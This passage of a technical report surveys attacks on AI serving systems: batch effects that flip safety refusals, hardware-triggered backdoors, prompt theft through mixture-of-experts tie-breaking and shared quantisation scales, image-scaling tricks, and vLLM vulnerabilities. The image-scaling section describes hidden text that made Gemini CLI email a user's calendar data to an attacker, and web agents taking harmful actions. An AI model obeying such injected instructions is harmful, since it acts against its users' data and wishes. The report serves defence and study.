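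Even if only some users need reproducible answers, providing them can slow everyone's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut total throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking the tokens of selected requests using a fixed order of operations, and regenerating any tokens that don't match.

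Neither vLLM nor SGLang turns on its deterministic mode by default. vLLM still describes its version, the batch-invariant mode, as a beta feature, supports it only on certain hardware, and lists the models its developers have tested it on. The mode has also had faults. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares two ways of generating the same text. The outputs should have matched with the mode on, but the test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware.

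Much of the demand for deterministic inference comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a training program adjusts the model's weights based on how good the answers are. The answers are often generated by a different program, so the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one of He's experiments, the model's performance collapsed partway through training because of this mismatch. It didn't collapse when both programs gave bit-identical results, or when the training included a statistical correction for the difference. However, exact agreement made the run described in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* 2.4 times slower.

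### Refusals that depend on the configuration

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it refuses harmful requests. If they send the test prompts one at a time but the live service processes requests in batches, a few results may not hold after release.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often this happens in small open models at temperature zero. Automatic scoring initially showed that changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of results on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then checked 63 of the changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate on safety prompts to about 0.16%.

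A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than other answers. Depending on the model, between zero and 2.39% of safety answers changed. Of these changes, 159 were from answering to refusing and 81 were from refusing to answering, which is more dangerous. The best predictor of unstable refusals was how often a model's text changed at all with the batch, which a developer can measure without harmful prompts.

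Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before. Under ordinary vLLM, the results changed again for 22 of them, all safety prompts, but none changed with the batch-invariant mode on. This is good evidence that the order of operations caused these changes, although the tests covered only three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on one type of GPU. The hand check also relied on a single reviewer.

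An attacker might try to exploit this by flooding a service with requests until a refusal flips. Another of Kadadekar's experiments varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect, but it could not have detected a change smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards a harmful answer. Batch sharing was confirmed in only 22.1% of cases, so the experiment doesn't establish whether such an attack would work.

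Even if such an attack worked, it would give an attacker little extra help on most chat services. These services normally choose tokens at random, so someone who repeats a forbidden request already gets a new chance of an answer each time. Batch effects matter more for systems such as automatic content filters that run at temperature zero because their owners expect consistent decisions.

Changing the number format can also change whether a model refuses a prompt. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for prompts that a model refuses in one format and answers harmfully in another, with the same underlying weights. Across several open models, the search succeeded in an average of 84.0% of cases when comparing two 16-bit floating-point formats, and 99.5% when comparing a 16-bit format with 8-bit integers. A model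 that passes a safety test in one format can therefore fail in another if someone looks for the right prompts, and developers usually test only one format. Because the search was deliberate, its success rates don't show how often ordinary prompts behave this way.

A safety test is therefore evidence about the model running with the number format, kernels and batch sizes used in the test. Kadadekar recommends repeating the test with the settings the live service will use. An operator who can't retest every setting could start with the number format, since Kadadekar reports that storing weights with fewer bits had much larger effects than batching.

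### Reproducing a suspicious answer

Batch-invariant kernels make incidents easier to investigate. To reproduce a suspicious answer, an engineer normally needs to know the size of the batch that produced it, which a busy service may not have recorded. With batch-invariant kernels, the engineer can rerun the request alone. If the result differs from the log by even one bit, the engineer can rule out other users' traffic as the cause and look for a changed setting, a fault or a false record.

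Such a service would also have helped with a fault like Anthropic's. A fully batch-invariant service gives the same reply to the same prompt every time at temperature zero, whether that reply is right or wrong. The engineers could then have reproduced a bad reply from the prompt alone. (This assumes that the invariance covered the token-selection step as well as the model itself, and that the fault didn't vanish when they turned on their debugging tools.)

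A calculation that gives identical results every time on one machine may not do so on another. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, ran 44 test calculations repeatedly on a Tesla T4 GPU and found that each gave bit-identical results every time, but warns against assuming the same of other hardware. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can also change its output, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that ordinary batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this. An outside auditor would therefore need a very similar machine to check a company's answers bit for bit.

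Batch invariance also has limits. Detent's guarantee applies only if each reply depends mathematically on its own request alone. One method of storing numbers in 8 bits breaks this condition because it sets a single scale for all the requests in a batch. A malicious supplier could also break it deliberately by building a model that passes information between users in the same batch.

### Repeatable answers and attackers

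Repeatable arithmetic doesn't remove an attack that relies on differences between machines. A model with a hardware-triggered backdoor can give the same wrong answer every time on one GPU and the right answer every time on another. A backdoor that appears only after compilation can be just as consistent.

Fixing the order of operations could make some attacks more reliable. When Möller and colleagues changed the batch size, their hardware-triggered backdoors sometimes stopped working. On a batch-invariant service, an attacker with the same kernels and type of GPU could work out the rounding in advance, without guessing how busy the service would be. A prompt that gets past a refusal because of a near-tie would also keep working until the operator changed something.

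An operator can make answers harder to predict and still keep them repeatable by adding keyed noise, which Möller and colleagues tested on image classifiers. A language model receives tokens instead of pixels, so the operator would have to add the noise to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

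## A sorting routine that leaks another user's prompt

Sharing a batch can also let one user read another's prompt. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) had a model process secret words in the same batch as an attacker's text, and recovered the words one letter at a time. The leak came from how PyTorch's top-k operation breaks ties, and no component was faulty. The researchers had to alter the model and give the attacker a great deal of control for the attack to work.

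### Experts with a limited number of places

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with a set of separate networks, called experts, and a router that scores each expert for each token. A token normally passes through only a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. This lets developers build a much larger model without a matching rise in computation per token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them, so it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, 2024).

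In token-choice routing, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for it. Some experts may then receive far more tokens than others, which wastes hardware. Developers therefore often set a capacity, the largest number of tokens an expert will process in one batch. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the tokens that score highest for it until it reaches its capacity, so every expert does the same amount of work.

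Yona and colleagues set the number of places per expert with the formula

K = B × L × γ / N

where B is the number of prompts in the batch, L is the length of the longest, N is the number of experts and γ is a factor the developer chooses. With 32 prompts, a longest prompt of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert has 160 places.

If no expert has room for a token, the layer drops it, so the token skips the experts and goes on to the next layer unchanged. Developers usually regard this as a small loss of quality, but it also lets one user's tokens determine whether the experts process another's, because all the users in a batch compete for the same places. Unlike the harmless batch effects from rounding, this would happen even in exact arithmetic.

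### Crowding out someone else's tokens

Hayes and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could use this competition to spoil another user's answer. They used a form of token-choice routing that fills each expert's places in batch order. The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last in a batch of eight, and the attacker wrote the other seven. Each expert could take at most 38 of the batch's 96 tokens.

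At first, Mixtral gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The attack program replaced random tokens in the attacker's prompts and kept any change that reduced the lead of "2" over "1". By round 60, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert. The victim's only token for that expert no longer fit, and "1" became the most likely answer.

This was an easy target, because the right answer led by only about six percentage points. The attack worked when each expert could take at most 20% or 40% of the tokens in the batch, but failed when the limit was 50% or higher. It also failed when the victim's prompt came first. Ordinary Mixtral isn't vulnerable because it has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one.

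### One place and two tokens

In the prompt-stealing attack, the attacker uses the same competition to learn what the victim wrote. A token's score depends on the token itself and on the text before it in the same prompt. If the attacker's prompt matches the victim's up to and including a given token, the router should therefore give that token the same score in both prompts.

Suppose the victim's message is "salt", each letter is one token, and the attacker already knows that it starts with "sal". The attacker fills all but one of an expert's places, then sends "sal" followed by a guessed letter. The guess and the victim's "t" now compete for the last place. The scores in this table are invented.

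| Guess | Score of the guess | Score of the victim's "t" | Attacker's prompt first | Victim's prompt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.71 | 0.64 | Guess gets the place | Guess gets the place |
| e | 0.52 | 0.64 | Layer drops the guess | Layer drops the guess |
| t | 0.64 | 0.64 | Guess gets the place | Layer drops the guess |

If the guess is wrong, the token with the higher score gets the place whatever the order of the prompts, but if the guess is right, the scores tie and the earlier token gets it. The attacker therefore sends the batch twice, reversing the order of the two prompts, and checks the output for their own prompt to see whether the guess lost its place. If it did, the attacker adds the guessed letter to the known text and starts on the next one.

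Preparing the batch takes more work than the table shows. The attacker writes 31 of the 32 prompts. One contains the guess, and another is long padding that increases L and so gives each expert more places. The other 29 contain tokens with very high scores for the chosen expert. Together they have to fill 159 of its 160 places, so each needs five or six such tokens. The attacker also has to try several positions for the last place, because the unknown part of the victim's message may take up places too.

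The attacker sees only the model's output scores and has to infer which experts processed a token. Yona and colleagues did this with a local copy of the model, switching experts on and off for one token to find the combination that reproduced the output. Two layers of eight experts give 2^16, or 65,536, combinations. To save time, they tried only those that differed from the most likely combination in at most four places, which leaves at most 2,517. Each additional layer multiplies the full number by 256, so the method quickly becomes impractical for deeper models.

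Confirming a suspected prompt is much easier and takes just two queries to the target model. The score of the prompt's last token depends on everything before it, so a tie there confirms the whole text. An attacker could use this to check whether someone had submitted a particular document.

### Why the list has to be longer than 32

The attack relies on top-k consistently keeping the earlier of two equal tokens. Yona and colleagues tested this in PyTorch 2.2.0 with lists of identical values. On a GPU, top-k returned a list of 33 in its original order but scrambled a list of 32.

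They traced the difference to PyTorch's source code. By their reading, the GPU version sorts up to 32 items with bitonic sort, a parallel method that can rearrange equal items. For longer lists it uses merge sort or radix sort, in versions that keep equal items in their original order. The padding prompt raised each expert's capacity to between 80 and 240 places, well above the 32-item limit for bitonic sort.

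On a CPU, PyTorch scrambled equal items at both lengths, because it uses different sorting routines that don't preserve their order. Yona and colleagues conclude that an attack there would need another way to exploit ties. Such an attack might still be possible, because if the CPU scrambled a given list the same way each time, an attacker could learn which positions win ties.

The attack depends on which equal items top-k leaves out. The published test returned every item in the list, so it shows only the order in which top-k returns equal items. NVIDIA's *Top-K*, the documentation for a similar GPU routine, treats the order of results and the choice among equal items as separate settings. In its example, the three largest values of 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 are the 10 and any two of the 8s. The attack's success is better evidence that PyTorch kept the earlier token.

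PyTorch doesn't promise this behaviour. Its current documentation page for *torch.topk* warns that the choice among tied elements may vary between calls. The version of that page from shortly before PyTorch 2.2.0 had no such warning. A reply in the forum thread *Function torch.max() return indices inconsistency between cup and gpu* explains that CPUs and GPUs may break ties differently, and that making them agree would slow GPUs down considerably. A routine speed improvement could therefore disable or re-enable the attack without anyone thinking of it as a security change.

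### What the attack recovered

Yona and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words as secret messages. They recovered 996 of the words in full, and 4,833 of the 4,838 letters. The attack needed about 100 queries to the target model per letter, plus many more to the local copy. To raise the success rate above 99%, they had to try all eight experts in the first layer and several lengths of padding.

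These results come from a model and a batch that differed greatly from those of an ordinary service:

| | In the experiment | Ordinary Mixtral or a typical service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | First two layers of Mixtral | All layers |
| Routing | Expert choice | Token choice without a capacity limit, in Mixtral's case |
| Tokens to guess from | 27 (lowercase letters and the space) | 32,000 for Mixtral |
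| Router scores | Rounded to five decimal places | Not deliberately rounded |
| Attacker's knowledge | All the weights | All the weights only if the model is public |
| Batch | Attacker chooses the order and writes 31 of 32 prompts | Serving program assembles it from incoming requests |
| Victim's prompt | Appears in every batch the attacker needs | Usually arrives once |

The obstacle in the last row is probably the hardest to overcome. At 100 queries per letter, a five-letter word has to appear in about 500 batches with the attacker's prompts. That might happen if a program kept resubmitting the same text, but not if a person were typing a question.

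The small vocabulary also helped the attack a lot. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the vocabulary, guessing each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take almost 120,000 queries. Yona and colleagues suggest using a language model to try likely words first, which should reduce that number.

Floating-point errors can make the router give slightly different scores to two copies of the same text, which breaks the tie the attack needs. Rounding the scores removed this difficulty. Batch-invariant kernels might also help an attacker by making the two scores match exactly.

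Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems. They expect it to improve, for instance by targeting the last expert layer, which might make it unnecessary to work out the token's route through the model.

### Leaks under newer methods

The tie-breaking attack doesn't carry over directly to the routing that many current models use. *XShare* (2026) describes the standard method as token choice, in which each token picks its highest-scoring experts. Without a capacity limit, another user's tokens can't take its place in those experts.

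Some newer methods make users' tokens depend on one another again to save time. Each token uses only a few experts, but a large batch can need almost all of them. In *XShare*'s measurements, a batch of 64 used 95% of the experts, and loading their weights from memory was slow. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, therefore let tokens use experts already loaded for other tokens. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) limits how many experts the whole batch can use.

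With these methods, another user's prompt can affect which experts process yours, so they lack the independence that protects ordinary token-choice models. Nobody seems to have published an attack on these methods, and an attacker would need a different technique because there is no last place to compete for.

An attacker on the same machine may also be able to see which experts run, even when users don't influence each other's results. *MoEcho* (2025) describes a version of Flush+Reload that works with main memory, because an expert is too large for the processor's cache. In a test on DeepSeekMoE, six of the 64 experts reloaded quickly, matching the six that the model uses per token. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used a processor's power-saving behaviour to tell which of two experts had run. This method was always right when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other, but experts in most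 models are more alike. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct text from records of which experts ran.

### A leak through a shared scale

Models without expert routing can also leak information between inputs in the same batch. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a shared prompt cache either. It exploits a form of quantisation that stores a layer's values in 8 bits and uses one scale for the whole batch.

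The scale depends on the largest and smallest values in the batch. Suppose the values range from −1 to 1. Dividing that range into 255 steps makes each step about 0.0078, and the attacker's value of 0.410 rounds to 0.408. If the victim's token contains a value of 2, the steps grow to about 0.0118 and the attacker's value rounds to 0.412 instead, which eventually changes the attacker's output.

The attacker identifies that token by running a copy of the model with one candidate after another until the output matches. A language model ranks the candidates so that the attacker tries the most likely ones first. If the weights are public, the attacker can run these tests offline, so the victim doesn't have to keep sending the same text.

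Foerster and colleagues tested three small models, with between 1 million and 135 million parameters, in batches of two. They assumed that the attacker could see only the probability of the most likely next token. In runs that finished within four hours, they recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens. When the text resembled a model's training data, they needed an average of 424 to 1,343 guesses per token, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing. But when they used a model trained on children's stories to help recover news articles, only 8 of 100 runs finished.

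The attack targets the stage when a model generates its reply token by token. Foerster and colleagues didn't attack a live service. In a real conversation, the reply would also depend on a prompt the attacker hasn't seen, which would probably make the search harder. Noise is another obstacle. When the researchers sent the same short prompt to a hosted Llama model 20 times at temperature zero, the probabilities varied between runs.

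Widely used software has the vulnerable setting. Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM used a shared scale by default when an operator turned on its online 8-bit floating-point mode. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch also shared a scale by default, and SGLang offered a shared scale as an option. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) reports more than 200 models on Hugging Face that unintentionally leaked information between batch entries because of dynamic quantisation.

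### Keeping users' tokens apart

The most reliable defence is to keep each user's calculations independent of other users' data. For quantisation, this means giving each token its own scale. Foerster and colleagues say this removes the leak completely and can also be faster and more accurate. Many serving modes already do this.

Expert-choice routing is harder to repair than token-choice routing. An operator could let each expert choose separately among each user's tokens, or batch only prompts from the same customer, but both would give up some of the efficiency of large shared batches. With token-choice routing, the operator can remove the capacity limit, which stops the crowding-out attack but wastes some memory and computation.

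Adding randomness takes fewer resources but gives weaker protection. Hayes and colleagues' attack failed when they either shuffled the batch or chose experts at random according to the router's probabilities, but they warn that neither method guarantees safety. Yona and colleagues suggest varying the capacity as well, so that an attacker can't tell where the last place will be.

Breaking ties at random would not be enough on its own, because a right guess would sometimes get the place and sometimes lose it, while a wrong guess would still give the same result every time. The attacker could send the same batch ten times and look for any variation. They would miss a right guess only if all ten ties went the same way, a probability of about 0.2%. Adding noise to the router's scores should work better, because the results of wrong guesses with similar scores would then vary too.

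A planned change to improve reproducibility could help this attack. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the routine currently supports only a fast mode that may keep any of the tied items. NVIDIA plans to make a deterministic mode the default, and in a tie that mode will keep the item that comes first in the list. The attack depends on this rule, which is harmless if all the items in the list belong to one user.

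An operator can test for leaks by holding one prompt fixed, changing the others in the batch and comparing its outputs. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* includes a batch-isolation checker that looks for cases where one prompt's output depends on the others. The comparison is easiest to interpret on a service with batch-invariant kernels.

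## Image resizing code that shows the model a different picture

An attacker who can only upload a picture may still be able to choose which image the model receives. Many vision systems shrink a photograph before passing it to the model. If the resizing code reads only some of the pixels, the attacker can change only those. For example, a person who opens the file could see a sheep while the model receives a picture of a wolf.

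### Why vision systems shrink pictures

The image classifier VGG19 accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Inception V3 accepts images of 299 by 299. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that all nine popular models they examined had a fixed input size. Even a system with its own camera may need to resize its images. Nvidia's sample self-driving models accepted images of 200 by 66 pixels, but none of the cameras the company recommended produced that size.

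Newer multimodal models, which accept both images and text, are often more flexible about image size, but the services built around them may still shrink large uploads to save computation.

### Eight pixels reduced to two

Suppose a row of eight grey pixels is resized to two. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and all eight are 200. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one source pixel for each output pixel. If it copies the first and the fifth, an attacker needs to change only those two to control the resized row.

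| Row | Grey values |
|---|---|
| Original | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Attacker's version | 20, 200, 200, 200, 90, 200, 200, 200 |
| Attacker's version, nearest neighbour | 20, 90 |
| Attacker's version, average of each four | 155, 172.5 |
| Attacker's version, Pillow's bilinear method | about 156, 180 |

The same thing happens vertically in a whole picture, so nearest-neighbour resizing reads only one pixel in sixteen. The altered pixels are sparse dots in the large image but make up the entire small one.

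Averaging prevents this attack because four pixels with an average of 20 must add up to 80, so none of them can stay at 200. Pillow's bilinear method has a similar effect because it blends six of the eight pixels into each output value.

The attacker also has to know which resizing method the victim uses. In this example, a routine that averages the two middle pixels of each group of four would read only unchanged pixels and return 200 twice.

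### A sheep that becomes a wolf

A preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), first set out the downscaling attack, and Xiao and colleagues later automated it. Their program looks for the smallest change Δ to a large, innocent picture S that makes the shrunken result match a chosen picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² so that every pixel of scale(S + Δ) is within ε of T

Common libraries shrink a picture in one direction and then the other, which is equivalent to multiplying it by two matrices of fixed weights. An attacker can recover those weights by resizing a black test image with a white diagonal. The attacker's program can then solve for the attack image one column or row at a time, which keeps the calculation manageable.

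With ε at 1% of the colour range, the attack worked on the default resizing methods of three frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which didn't disclose their resizing settings. They made test images that each contained four small pictures, each designed to appear under a different setting. They could then tell which setting a service used from the label it returned. Testing every combination of 100 sizes and six resizing methods took 150 queries and a few minutes.

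The researchers then hid a picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every one. Azure's tags included "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the images. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and were working on fixes when the paper appeared, while Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing solutions.

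An attacker could use this to get a forbidden picture past a content filter, or to poison training data. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes using it to hide manipulated training images. A person checking the full-size picture sees nothing wrong, but the model trains on a smaller version that contains the backdoor trigger. In a 2020 TU Braunschweig press release, Konrad Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

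### Kernel width and scaling factor

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why some resizing routines are vulnerable and others aren't. In image processing, a kernel is the window of source pixels that a routine combines into one output pixel, not the small processor routine that carries the same name. If the kernel is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share of source pixels that the routine reads is at most

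(σ / β)²

A bilinear routine with a fixed width of 2 therefore reads at most a quarter of the pixels when β is 4, and a sixteenth when β is 8. The attacker can raise β by uploading a larger picture.

The remedy is to widen the kernel as β grows, so that every source pixel counts. This is a form of anti-aliasing, which smooths out detail too fine for the small picture to represent. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that their defaults differed:

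| Library, as tested in 2020 | Default method | Kernel width | Could it hide a picture from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV 4.1, used by Caffe | Bilinear | 2 | Yes |
| TensorFlow 1.14 | Bilinear | 2 | Yes |
| Pillow 6.0, called directly | Nearest neighbour | 1 | Yes |
| Pillow 6.0, called through PyTorch | Bilinear | 2β | No |

The last column rests partly on a study in which 36 people named what they saw in attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once β was above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed them. The attack still produced the attacker's label in 87% of cases with Pillow's bilinear method, so the wide kernel doesn't stop the attack, but it does make the hidden picture visible to people.

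Pillow fixed this weakness in its default in version 7.0 by switching from nearest neighbour to bicubic scaling. OpenCV 4 and TensorFlow 2 kept bilinear scaling with a fixed kernel as the default, and TensorFlow 2 smooths the picture only if the developer turns on the `antialias` option. Defaults can change again, so it's safer to test the installed version. A simple test is to shrink a picture of random black and white pixels by a factor of eight. A safe routine returns a fairly even grey, and a vulnerable one returns strong speckle.

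### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

With a multimodal assistant, the hidden picture can contain written instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it is processing as a command. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a blog post by a security company, reports successful attacks on six products or interfaces:

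- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

In the most serious demonstration, the researchers stole data through Gemini CLI. They had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets an assistant act in other applications, and kept the connection's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. When the user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the shrunken version contained instructions that made the assistant email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker through Zapier.

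To make such an image, Trail of Bits starts with a picture that has large dark areas. Its program, Anamorpher, brightens the pixels that bicubic scaling weights most heavily. When the picture shrinks, the dark background turns red, while the letters stay black and become readable. The researchers first had to identify each product's resizing method, so they sent each product checkerboards, concentric circles and other test patterns.

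Users had little chance of noticing the difference, because Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the one the model received.

The blog post includes no replies from the companies. According to a summary by AllMind AI, a market-news service, Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arose only if users turned off safeguards, so it was not a vulnerability in the default configuration. This second-hand account is compatible with the researchers' own, because the automatic approval came from the Zapier configuration. Google's reply addresses the data theft better than the underlying problem, because on Vertex AI Studio the model received a different picture from the one the user saw, whatever permissions the assistant had.

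A later talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Later attacks on multimodal models

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) automatically adjusted images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, but the evidence is weak because the trials used only 20 images and the abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5%. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but its figures imply a typical change of about 18 to 22 colour steps per pixel, which many people would probably see as noise.

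In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid text by using an image generator to work the letters into busy textures such as foliage or woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful if a model didn't report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after they shrank the picture.

At 64 by 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in an average of 58.75% of 300 cases across four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. Few services are likely to shrink a picture to 64 by 64, and the researchers describe that size as a stress test. They judged success by the models' answers and didn't check whether people could read the text in the large picture.

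In a test with web-browsing agents, the images made the agents much more likely to notice the hidden instructions, but harmful actions remained rare. They occurred in 4.00% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.67% with GPT-4o, compared with 2.33% and 1.67% for the baselines.

### Why a more robust model doesn't help

Robust training prepares a model for slight changes to its input, but a scaling attack can replace that input entirely. The attacker makes small or sparse changes to the full-size picture so that resizing it produces a different one, such as a clear photograph of a wolf. A model that labels the resized picture a wolf has classified it correctly. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would work even on a network immune to adversarial examples.

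A robustness certificate has the same limitation, because the wolf is far outside the range of pictures the certificate covers. Retraining or replacing the model doesn't help either if its pictures still go through the same resizing code.

Better vision could make a multimodal assistant more vulnerable, because the model would read faint hidden text more reliably. Training it to ignore instructions inside images might prevent some of the harm, but the model would still describe the wrong picture to a user who asked what was in the file.

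### Defences and their limits

The most direct fix is area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block the same weight. All three libraries offer it. Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks against it. Both produced the attacker's label every time, but they overwrote so much of the original that parts of the hidden picture were visible in every image. One attack typically had to change about half the pixels.

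Averaging can blur details that a model needs, and it is slower than nearest neighbour. It also leaves faint traces of the attack, so the model may still not give the image its original label. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing routine will read with the median of nearby pixels that it won't read. In the eight-pixel example, this would restore both altered pixels to 200. The filter recovered the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images and took far less time than running the classifier.

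These repairs work against sparse altered pixels, but they barely helped against the textured images of Zhao and colleagues, where area averaging lowered the success rate only from 68% to 67%. The letters in those images are probably broad patterns of light and dark, which survive averaging. Anti-aliasing makes the small picture represent the large one fairly, but a viewer may still notice different things in each.

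Zhao and colleagues got better results by comparing several sizes of each image. Their detector rejects an image if text appears consistently in nine smaller versions but not in the large one. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker had adapted to it. It rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests. However, it needs ten views of every image, which could require a lot of computing for a busy service.

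*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that attacks that alter individual pixels can be detected reliably when they replace the whole downscaled image, and that results are strong when they change only a minor part of it. Detecting partial changes matters for assistants because a hidden instruction may fill just one corner of the image.

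Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not downscaling them, which leaves no skipped pixels for an attacker to exploit. But a classifier that accepts only 224 by 224 pixels would then have to reject almost every photograph from a phone, and Xiao and colleagues considered this impractical for many internet services.

If a service has to shrink pictures, Trail of Bits say it should always show the user the version the model receives. The preview has to come from the same resizing code, or it may show a different picture. Web browsers can also change the preview when they resize it for display. Xiao and colleagues made a picture of a sheep that turned into a wolf when several browsers resized it. A preview doesn't help with automatic filters or web-browsing agents, because nobody is watching the pictures they handle.

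Trail of Bits considers the most important defence to be requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can start a sensitive action. This would have stopped the theft of the calendar data even with the vulnerable resizing code in place. It wouldn't protect a content filter, because a wrong label does harm without any further action. There may be no defect in the resizing code to patch, as with rounding differences but unlike with a memory error in an image decoder.

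## Security flaws that the vLLM serving program took over from its dependencies

An attacker may also reach a model through ordinary security flaws in the program that serves it. The open-source serving program vLLM has had a series of them since 2025. Some came directly from a package that vLLM depends on, and others from a wrong assumption about what a package guaranteed.

The vLLM project published an advisory for each flaw in this table. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

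| Flaw | Affected from | Fixed in | Software involved | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-25183, predictable cache keys for text | All earlier versions | 0.7.2 | Python | Low |
| CVE-2025-46722, incomplete cache keys for images | 0.7.0 | 0.9.0 | Pillow | Medium |
| CVE-2025-46570, timing leak from the cache | All earlier versions | 0.9.0 | vLLM itself | Low |
| CVE-2025-62164, unchecked sparse tensors | 0.10.2 | 0.11.1, incompletely | PyTorch | High |
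| CVE-2026-22778, video decoder overflow | 0.8.3 | 0.14.1 | OpenCV, FFmpeg and Pillow | Critical |

### How the prefix cache finds a match

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. vLLM keeps the intermediate values it computes for such text in a prefix cache and reuses them. This works because a token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

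vLLM divides each prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and gives each block a key. It calculates the key with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed size. The calculation includes the previous block's key, so if two prompts have the same key for their third block, all three blocks should be identical.

Two different texts can occasionally have the same key, which is called a collision. vLLM would then reuse the values for the wrong text, and the model would answer as if part of the prompt had been different.

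### A change in Python 3.12

vLLM calculated the keys for text with `hash()`, a function built into Python. Python uses this function to find entries in its own dictionaries, where collisions are harmless because Python also checks that the entries are really equal. vLLM's cache relied on the key alone.

Python gives a whole number the same hash on every machine, and tokens are whole numbers. vLLM's cache keys were hard to predict only because vLLM used None, Python's value for "nothing", in place of the missing previous key when it hashed the first block. The hash of None varied between runs until Python 3.12 made it constant. According to GitHub's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), someone who knew which prompts were in use could then deliberately fill the cache with a text that collided with one of them.

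vLLM's maintainers estimated that a cache of 50,000 messages averaging 300 tokens would have one accidental collision per trillion requests. That figure is consistent with 64-bit keys and 16-token blocks. The cache would hold about 940,000 blocks and each new prompt would have about 19, which gives roughly 18 million chances of a match among 1.8 × 10^19 possible keys. The estimate doesn't cover deliberate collisions, because it assumes that keys behave like random numbers, and an attacker would choose text whose key matches.

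Version 0.7.2 replaced the constant with a value that changes every time vLLM starts. The maintainers acknowledged that a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 would be the best protection but would need more time and memory. Python itself needed no fix, because it had never guaranteed that the hash of None would be unpredictable.

### Two pictures with the same key

vLLM also caches results for images. To calculate an image's key, it used a Pillow function, `tobytes()`, that returns the pixel values as one long row. The row doesn't include the image's width or height, so two different pictures can have the same key.

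Suppose an image file contains six grey pixels with the values 0, 255, 0, 255, 0 and 255, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

| Dimensions | Rows of pixels | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
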